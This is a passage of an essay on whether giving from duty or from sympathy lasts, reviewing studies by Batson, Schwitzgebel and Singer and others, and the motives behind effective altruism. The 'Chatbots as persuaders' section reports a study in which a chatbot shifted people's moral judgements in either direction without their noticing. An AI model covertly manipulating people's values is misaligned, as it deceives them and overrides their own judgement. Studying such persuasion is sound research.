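Questionnaires about motives can blur this difference further. Pavey and colleagues measured autonomous motivation with four statements, including that helping was "consistent with my life goals" and that the person believed it was the best thing to do. Clara could agree with both. Their three statements about controlled motivation concerned other people's pressure, disappointment and approval, which don't motivate her. But researchers who measure introjection often ask about an inner "should", and Clara might agree with that too, even if she is contented,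 because she believes she should give.

Gebauer and colleagues (2008) list "duty" as a keyword next to "pressure" in *Pleasure and pressure based prosocial motivation*. They found that people who helped because of pressure reported more negative feelings and were no higher in self-esteem or life satisfaction than others. Nietzsche's guilty donor would fit this description. But if a scale groups fear of criticism with reasoned conviction, the fear alone may explain a bad result.

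### Empathy and choosing to help

Pavey and colleagues ran three studies on how empathy leads to helping. In the first, 70 people read about someone who could not work after a car accident. Those who felt more sympathy were more willing to offer time and money and gave more autonomous reasons for helping. In the second study, 166 students filled in a questionnaire about their empathy, motives and plans, then reported two weeks later what they had done for charities, friends and strangers. Autonomous motivation correlated at 0.51 with what they intended to do and at 0.33 with what they said they had done. The correlations for controlled motivation were close to zero.

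The gap between intending and doing matters because most experiments on helping measure only what people are willing to do. Two weeks is also very short compared with how long a person may remain a donor.

In the third study, an experiment, 59 participants read about a woman having a breakdown. Half were told to imagine her feelings and half to stay objective and remember the details. Those who imagined her feelings were more willing to give her their time, scoring 3.7 on a five-point scale against 2.9 for the others. They also gave more autonomous reasons for helping, but not more controlled ones. Pavey and colleagues concluded that empathy makes people want to help rather than feel pressured to.

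Anna's experience is probably like this. But no group in the experiment read the story without instructions. In a 2020 meta-analysis of experiments of this type by William McAuliffe and colleagues, people who tried to stay objective felt less concern than people given no instructions, while trying to imagine the other person's feelings did not reliably increase it. So Pavey's instructions may have suppressed sympathy in one group instead of raising it in the other. If so, people feel some concern by default, as Mencius thought, and it is easier to reduce than to increase. That would be discouraging for Clara if she hoped to become like Ben by picturing the refugees' lives.

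We can't tell from the studies whether principle does as well as sympathy, because Anna and a contented Clara would both count as autonomous and no study separated the two. Participants who gave autonomous reasons also tended to be more sympathetic, so the good results may come more from people like Anna.

### What recipients notice

Stocker's hospital patient was disappointed to learn that her friend had come out of duty. Weinstein and Ryan's last two studies come closer than any others to testing whether real recipients can feel a difference in the helper's motive. In both, one student could help another with a laboratory task. In one study the experimenters measured the helper's motive, and in the other they changed it by presenting the help either as a free choice or as something the helper ought to do. When the help was freely chosen, both the helper and the recipient benefited.

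Recipients may have noticed that a willing helper was friendlier or tried harder. Unlike the hospital cook's soup, help given in person can be worse when the helper feels pressured. Still, these students were strangers who met once, and an experimenter had just told the unwilling ones what they ought to do. Clara judges for herself what she ought to do. If she sat with the dying man, she might be attentive and unhurried, and he might never guess that she hadn't come out of affection.

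Recipients' beliefs about a helper's motive also matter. Yang, Li and colleagues report four studies of this in *Perception of helper's autonomous motivation increases recipient's prosocial behaviour intentions*. When people thought a helper had acted autonomously, they felt more grateful, and their gratitude made them more inclined to help others. This gives charities a practical reason to care how their donors seem, but it is weaker evidence about hollowness than it appears, because a skilled actor could make people grateful without caring about them. The finding also doesn't apply to Clara, since the people who eat the food she pays for have no beliefs about her.

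### Taking shocks for Elaine

None of these studies shows what sympathetic people ultimately want. Anna might help because she wants strangers to live, or because the news upsets her and sending money makes the feeling go away. The American psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades designing experiments to tell such motives apart. He used "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate, warm, softhearted and tender towards someone in need.

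One experiment, from 1981, works as follows. I take the procedure from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*.

1. A student watches what seems to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, who is doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random. It is really a recording, and Elaine is an actor.
2. Beforehand, the student reads a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests. For half the students, her answers closely match their own, which makes them feel more empathy for her. For the rest, her answers are very different.
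3. Elaine is clearly suffering, and explains that a childhood trauma has made her unusually sensitive to shocks.
4. The experimenter asks whether the student would take her place.
5. Half the students know that if they refuse, they can leave. The others know that they will have to watch eight more trials.

If people help only to end their own discomfort, leaving should suit them just as well. So sympathetic students should help less when leaving is easy. If they want Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving won't give them what they want, and they should help either way. The shares who agreed to take the shocks were these:

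| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Little empathy | 18% | 64% |
| Much empathy | 91% | 82% |

Only the students who felt little empathy behaved as egoists would. The sample of 44 students was too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but Batson's group found the same pattern in several further experiments.

In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tested the egoistic explanation that sympathetic students helped Elaine because they expected to keep thinking about her after they left, so leaving would be no escape. The researchers led some people to expect that they would soon forget what they had seen, and sympathetic people still helped. Batson's group also tested whether sympathetic people help only because they fear disapproval. Students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could offer to spend time with her. Those who had imagined her feelings offered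 more time even when they believed that nobody, including Janet, would know if they refused.

Batson and Shaw (*Evidence for Altruism*, 1991) concluded that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. Their evidence supports Feinberg's reply to the egoists and suggests that people like Anna exist. However, the low-empathy row doesn't necessarily describe Clara. Those students had not read an argument or concluded that they ought to help, so the experiment doesn't show what a sense of duty would have added.

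Sympathy also had limits. In one version, the students learned that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a lot of empathy then tended to leave if they could. Batson had expected this, since people can want to help but want to avoid pain even more. Still, critics who think people stop acting from duty when helping becomes hard have little reason to assume that people keep acting from affection.

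### When sympathy and principle conflict

In another experiment, published in 1995, Batson and colleagues had students listen to an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for a charity's help. The students could move her up the list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of those who had tried to stay objective, 33 per cent moved her, compared with 73 per cent of those who had imagined her feelings. Pavey and colleagues cite this research as evidence that empathy can lead people to break a principle of fairness they otherwise follow.

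This is evidence for Kant's claim that sympathy goes wrong, which he made without any. The students favored Sheri over children they had not heard, much as King Xuan favored the ox. It would be unfair to call them worse people for this, since they cared about a child who, as far as they knew, was really suffering. But if Anna responds to whichever story reaches her, she can do the same every month without noticing. Clara at least considers everyone she could help when she asks where money does the most good.

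In 1997, Batson's group tested moral principle separately as a motive, and it did badly. They asked students to assign two tasks, a pleasant one with a chance of a prize and a dull one with none, to themselves and another participant. The instructions said that most people think flipping a coin is fairest, and the experimenters provided a coin. In one study, ten of the twenty students flipped it in private, and nine of those ten gave themselves the pleasant task. With a fair coin and honest reporting, at least nine of ten would get the pleasant task only about 1% of the time.

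Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the wish to look fair without giving anything up. In a later study, students who flipped the coin in front of a mirror followed the result, so the principle did guide people when they could not avoid looking at themselves. The experimenters had suggested that principle only a few minutes earlier, whereas Clara has lived by hers for some time. Her monthly payment also means she doesn't have to decide in private each time, as the students did with the coin. But if she ever has to decide again with nobody watching, she may convince herself that this year is an exception.

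### One child and many

Sympathy is also a weaker motive when there are many victims. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

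Small and colleagues also told some people about this bias. Those people gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims, which in Dai's terms is dividing instead of multiplying.

Other studies have varied the number of victims rather than whether people know a victim's name and face. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) showed people either one child from Darfur or eight. Compassion was lower for the eight, but only among people who expected to be asked for a donation. Cameron and Payne inferred that people dampen their own feelings when they sense that caring will be expensive, so a weaker response to mass suffering doesn't simply reflect a limit on our capacity to feel.

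Later work has weakened the best-known part of this research. A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) found that people do give more to an identified victim, but the effect is very small (a correlation of about 0.05). Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman then reanalysed those studies and found signs that journals had mostly published the successes. When they repeated parts of the 2007 research with about a thousand people, Rokia had no advantage over statistical victims, so there was no bias for a warning to correct. The donations were hypothetical, so the original result may still hold with real money. But the evidence no longer justifies relying on the claim that one child reliably moves people more than millions do.

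Maier and colleagues thought their results showed plain scope insensitivity, since people offered about the same amount however many victims there were. Anna would learn from such sympathy that somebody needs help, but not how much. The number of victims does matter in Singer's argument, because every additional death is another very bad thing that someone could prevent. Clara still might not send more, since she chose in advance to give a tenth of her income, and the payment is the same in a year of famine as in any other.

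## People persuaded to give: experiments and effective altruism

Clara read an essay and started giving. Studies of rescuers and volunteers don't show how often this happens, because those people were already helping when researchers found them. Other researchers have given people arguments and then checked what they ate or gave away. Effective altruism is a longer but less controlled test, since many of its members joined after reading Singer or someone like him.

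### Ethics professors and their dinners

If moral arguments change conduct, people who study them for a living might be expected to behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight matters, including voting, giving blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. The figures on meat and charity were these:

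| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Had given nothing to charity in 2008 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Typical share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it at dinner. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude from this and related work that ethicists behave, on average, no differently from other professors. In a 2013 blog post, *the moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schwitzgebel imagines an ethicist who reads Singer, weighs the objections, decides that eating meat is wrong, teaches the material and goes on eating as before. She has accepted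 the conclusion without deciding to act on it, which Clarke-Doane thinks is always possible.

A survey can't show how these professors would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors are settled in their ways, and that any effect philosophy had on them came when they were students. But if it had an effect then, they should still eat noticeably less meat than chemists do.

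### What students bought for lunch

In a column for The Jordan Times, Singer recalled students who had become vegetarian, begun giving to people in extreme poverty or changed their career plans after his classes. He and the philosopher Bradford Cokelet therefore joined Schwitzgebel in an experiment at the University of California, Riverside. Singer and Cokelet predicted that a class on the ethics of meat would lead students to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

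In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,143 students into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, then discussed it for fifty minutes. The other did the same with an article by Singer on giving to the poor. The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction. Many students seem to have cut down on meat a little, but only one looked like a new vegetarian.

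It is less clear that the argument did this by convincing them. More students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (43 per cent, against 29 per cent in the other group), but students' opinions were only weakly correlated with what they bought (−0.13). Students in the meat group could also watch a film with footage from factory farms, and all their teaching assistants were vegetarians, so disgust or the assistants' example may account for part of the effect.

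The same team tried to separate these influences. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, showed the film in only about half of the discussion classes and used mostly meat-eating assistants. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among students who saw the film, and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who didn't. The second drop was barely statistically significant, and both figures come from the receipts of just 113 students. But students who only read and talked changed their opinions as much as those who saw the film, and were just as willing to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. I think a fairly dry argument probably did change what some of them ate.

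In the first experiment, the effect did not appear to fade over several weeks. The team had hoped to follow the later students for a year or more, but the Covid pandemic prevented it. The longest record comes from a similar study by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, who tracked 215 economics students at Occidental College for a whole academic year. After a talk on meat, climate and health, the share of meat in the students' purchases fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its starting level. Because the talk also appealed to the students' own health, the study wasn't a pure test of a moral argument.

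In the first experiment, students who had read Singer's article on giving were less inclined than students who had read about meat to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries, an awkward result for Singer. Singer's readers may have resented the criticism, or they may have seen for the first time how much they would have to give up, since he counts spending $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

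### Giving away a prize

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested an argument much like the one Clara read. They told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much they would give to an effective charity. Before answering, some read a version of the drowning child argument, which added that evolution may explain why nearby children move us more than distant ones. Others saw a picture of one poor child and read about her, and some got both appeals. The researchers analysed answers from 975 people.

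| What people saw first | Average gift from a possible $100 |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| The appeal about one child | $45.51 |
| The argument, then the child | $47.40 |
| The child, then the argument | $43.94 |

The argument raised gifts by about six dollars, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. The four appeals did not differ reliably from one another. People who read the argument said they were a little more upset than people who read nothing, but they reported no more sympathy for poor children and no stronger sense of responsibility. The argument apparently increased their giving without making them feel more like Anna or, by their own account, think more like Clara.

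Schwitzgebel had found it hard to write an argument that raised donations at all. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) describes four experiments comparing arguments with a story about a child whom donations had helped. In several such attempts, stories raised donations but arguments did not. In 2019, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman therefore offered a prize for an argument that could raise donations, and they received about a hundred entries.

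Nautilus' *This Philosophical Argument Convinced People to Give More to Charity* gives Schwitzgebel's account of the contest. The organisers picked twenty entries, tested them on about 2,500 people and put the best five through a second round. Each reader had a one in ten chance of a $10 bonus and could promise some of it to charity. Readers of the five finalists gave between $3.32 and $3.98 on average, while people who read a passage from a school physics textbook gave $2.58. Singer and Lindauer's entry won, although Schwitzgebel reports no detectable difference among the five.

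Their argument was about trachoma, an infection that can blind people and is cheap to treat. They wrote that most of us would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight, that $25 can save a stranger's, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's. Like Mencius with King Xuan's ox, they started from something their readers already cared about. They concluded that giving is good, not that it is a duty.

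Schwitzgebel noticed the resemblance to Mencius. When his team later tested ninety of the submitted arguments, each on about a hundred people, he asked a graduate student to pick out those that reasoned from near to far. He reports in *what types of argument convince people* (2024) that the student found six, which raised $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the others. Six arguments are too few to show whether this kind of reasoning increases giving, particularly as they differed from the rest in other ways. Arguments that appealed to the reader's self-interest, for example by promising that giving feels good, did worse than those that didn't. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* concludes more firmly from the same research that arguments work better when they mention children, concrete results and large benefits at a small cost.

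Stories still seem to raise donations more than arguments do. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, compared a recipient's own testimony with a Singer-style argument, a set of facts about cash transfers and two exercises in imagining someone else's position. All five raised donations, and the testimony raised them most. In a later experiment, they gave some people figures showing that the transfers worked very well and others figures showing that they did almost nothing. The two groups gave about the same, so the figures raised donations regardless of how effective they showed the transfers to be.

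Participants chose to make all these donations a few minutes after reading, from a prize they might never receive, whereas Clara donates from her earnings every month. Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity* (2020) reports a suggestion from Lindauer's team that feelings wear out with time and repetition, while an argument might last because it changes what people believe. If so, Clara would be more likely than Anna to keep giving, but the experiment couldn't test this because it ended the day it began. A philosophy teacher who commented on Schwitzgebel's post said that several of his students gave money after reading Singer, but the ones he followed up had stopped once the course was over. He suspected that they had noticed how demanding the argument's conclusion is.

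### Chatbots as persuaders

Unlike a printed argument, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In one of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people talked to either an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) likewise found that language models wrote more effective donation appeals than people did, in two experiments with 1,300 participants in total.

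The things that change people's opinions may differ from the things that get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes conversations that increased the share of people signing real petitions by more than ten percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most were not especially good at getting people to sign, and giving people information affected their opinions more than their signing. This fits the weak link between what the Riverside students thought about meat and what they bought.

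These experiments measured what people did straight after the conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) covers a longer period but only measures judgements. Fifty-three people rated invented moral situations and discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and had moved further two weeks later. The participants didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

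Clara's critics could use this against her, since a persuader that can push people either way could presumably give her an objection she can't answer, whether or not premise 4 is true. But nobody in these experiments tried to talk an established donor out of giving, and ratings of invented situations are easier to change than a donation someone has made for years.

### Obligation, opportunity or neither

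Effective altruists often give for reasons they can state as an argument, but they disagree about what should motivate them. Singer talks of obligation, while Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, prefers to talk of excitement. In *Excited altruism*, a 2013 post on GiveWell's blog, he denies that effective altruists suppress their passions for the sake of reason. He says his passion is finding the problems that other donors neglect. He and his co-founder took pay cuts when they left finance, but he doesn't call this a sacrifice, because they like the new work better. He hopes others will also help out of excitement rather than guilt.

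One reader asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up passionate about a soup kitchen and bored with GiveWell. He said the decision would be tough and he might well choose the soup kitchen. His answer shows that excitement can be as unreliable as an argument. Clara would have stayed at GiveWell as long as she thought it did more good.

Another reader found it far more satisfying to help people in person, and gave to distant strangers because reason required it. Karnofsky accepted that some people might be like this, but said that he wasn't. The same reader agreed with critics that effective altruists are quick to abandon a cause, and pointed out that GiveWell had stopped recommending the charity VillageReach. Donors who move their money to wherever it will help more are still helping strangers, though the staff of VillageReach might call this instability.

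In *Altruistic motivations*, Soares rejects both obligation and excitement as motives for altruism. He says that guilt and shame motivate people badly and that the obligations people impose on themselves often do harm. He also finds it disturbing to call giving an exciting opportunity. He compares this to a stranger bringing the "great news" that a mad scientist has wired a bomb under Tokyo to your bank account, and that you can disarm it for only $500. If saving a life is that cheap, he thinks, something has gone terribly wrong. He tells readers to drop their obligations and do what they want. If they then find that a life serving only themselves is hollow, or that they care about other people after all, he will be honoured to have them at his side.

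A commenter on the essay defended excitement. The commenter had always known that the world was full of misery, and had shut the feeling away because nothing seemed to help, so it was exciting to learn that something could. In the example's terms, this person already knew about the bomb and had just discovered a way to disarm it. That seems a good answer, and it describes someone who cared before hearing any argument.

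There is a little evidence that guilt is a poor way to persuade people to give. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter* (2026) analyses 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate part of their earnings, and reports that attempts to make the other person feel guilty backfired. But the persuaders chose their own tactics, and some may have tried guilt only when the other person was already refusing. Feeling guilty also differs from believing that one has a duty, as Kant's remark about the cheerful heart implies.

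The most serious objection to Soares is that his advice applies to everyone, so if people should just do what they want, a sadist should hurt people. The commenter who raised this objection added that if there are no facts about what anyone ought to do, "do what you want" is no more correct than "do what helps others the most".

I think the best reply is that Soares is giving advice to a particular audience, not stating a principle about what is right. A doctor who tells a patient recovering from anorexia to eat whatever she likes isn't giving that advice to diabetics. Soares is writing for people who already help, or want to, and who have come to feel that it is a punishment. They could drop their obligations and still stop the sadist, because anyone who cares about his victims has a motive to stop him. Foot's volunteers could likewise fight for liberty without thinking of themselves as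 conscripts.

This reply lets Soares oppose the sadist but not tell him that he is making a mistake, a limit Williams accepted in the case of the bad husband. It also doesn't answer Singer's argument. As the same commenter observed, whether we have obligations is a separate question from whether it is healthy to dwell on them. If Clara owes the refugees help, putting the duty out of her mind doesn't cancel it, any more than it would cancel a debt.

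### A kidney for a stranger

Zell Kravinsky, who made a fortune in real estate near Philadelphia, took an argument much further than Clara has. Ian Parker profiled him in *The New Yorker* in 2004, and Singer wrote about him in *The New York Times Magazine* two years later. Kravinsky gave almost all of his roughly $45 million to charity, keeping a modest family house and enough for ordinary expenses. He then learned that thousands of people die each year while waiting for a kidney, and in 2003 he gave one of his to a stranger. His reasoning, as Singer reports it, was roughly this:

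1. The operation carries about a 1 in 4,000 risk of killing the donor.
2. Without a kidney, the stranger will die.
3. So to refuse is to value one's own life at 4,000 times the stranger's.
4. Nobody is entitled to value their own life that highly.

The second step is too strong, since dialysis keeps many patients alive for years and another donor may turn up. The third leaves out the pain of surgery and the weeks of recovery. But the argument still holds after large corrections. If the kidney had only a one in ten chance of making the difference between life and death, refusing would still mean valuing one's own life 400 times as much as the stranger's.

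Kravinsky's wife objected that one of their own children might need a kidney some day. Singer thought Kravinsky loved his children as much as any normal parent does, but Kravinsky did not believe this justified valuing their lives thousands of times more than other children's. He went ahead with the operation. Later, to appease his wife, he returned to real estate, made more money and bought the family a larger house. According to Singer, he still meant to give away as much as he could while keeping the peace at home.

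Three years after the operation, neither fatigue nor a better argument had stopped Kravinsky. He had made concessions because the people he lived with did not fully share his principle but bore some of its burden. He could not have taken the kidney back even if he had met an unanswerable objection the morning after the operation, whereas Clara can cancel next month's payment.

The case shows that reasoning can lead someone to donate a kidney, but not that it can do so without compassion, since a man who gives millions to health charities may well have felt for the sick all along. Journalists also chose the case because it was extreme. They would not profile someone who read about him, did the same calculation and kept both kidneys.

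### Who keeps giving

We need figures on ordinary members to learn how long people like Clara stay involved. In *How Long Do EAs Stay in EA?* (2019), Peter Hurford used the movement's own surveys to estimate that about 60 per cent of those who join are still involved after four or five years. If people left at a steady rate, about 11 per cent of those remaining would leave each year, and only about a tenth of the original group would be left after twenty years.

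Members probably don't leave at a steady rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the new members are firmly committed and have a 2 per cent chance of leaving each year, while the other half are trying the movement out and have a 25 per cent chance. After four and a half years, 59 per cent remain, close to Hurford's estimate. But most of the uncommitted have left by then, so departures slow, and about 34 per cent remain after twenty years. The early figures fit both a steady rate of leaving and a mix of members like this one, so we can't use them to determine which is true of Clara.

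People may leave the movement and keep donating, or attend every meeting and give nothing. Pledges are therefore better evidence of whether people keep helping. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income until they retire and to record their donations on its website. In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, it found that average recorded giving per pledger did not fall as pledges got older. Fewer pledgers recorded donations as time passed, but those who did recorded larger amounts.

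This is good news for a charity that needs the money, but it is weaker evidence that individual pledgers keep giving. If a hundred pledgers give $2,000 each, and ten years later fifty of them give $4,000 each and the rest give nothing, the average is still $2,000 even though half have stopped. However, some pledgers who no longer report their donations may still be giving and have just tired of filling in the form.

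Non-response can distort a survey just as badly. If 1,000 people take a pledge, 400 of them answer a questionnaire years later, and 320 of those say they still give, then 80 per cent of those who answered have kept the pledge. The figure for all 1,000 could be as low as 32 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer has stopped giving, or as high as 92 per cent, if they all still give. It is probably closer to 32 per cent, because people don't like to report that they have broken a promise.

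Even a perfect record of who stopped giving wouldn't settle Clara's case, because it wouldn't show what had moved each person to start. People who sign a lifelong pledge differ from those who read the same essay and don't sign, and one likely difference is that they already cared. Some, like the commenter who knew about the bomb, were already concerned and needed only to hear that something could be done. Others had only a respect for arguments, and many must have had some of each. If pledgers turned out to be very steady, Clara's defenders could attribute this to the argument and her critics could attribute it to affection.

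Asking long-standing donors why they began won't help much, because they may now remember their reasons differently, as the rescuers may have done. Researchers would have to ask new donors, in the month they start, whether they would still give if they came to think giving was optional. Their charities could then record who stops giving, because banks notify them when a regular payment ends.
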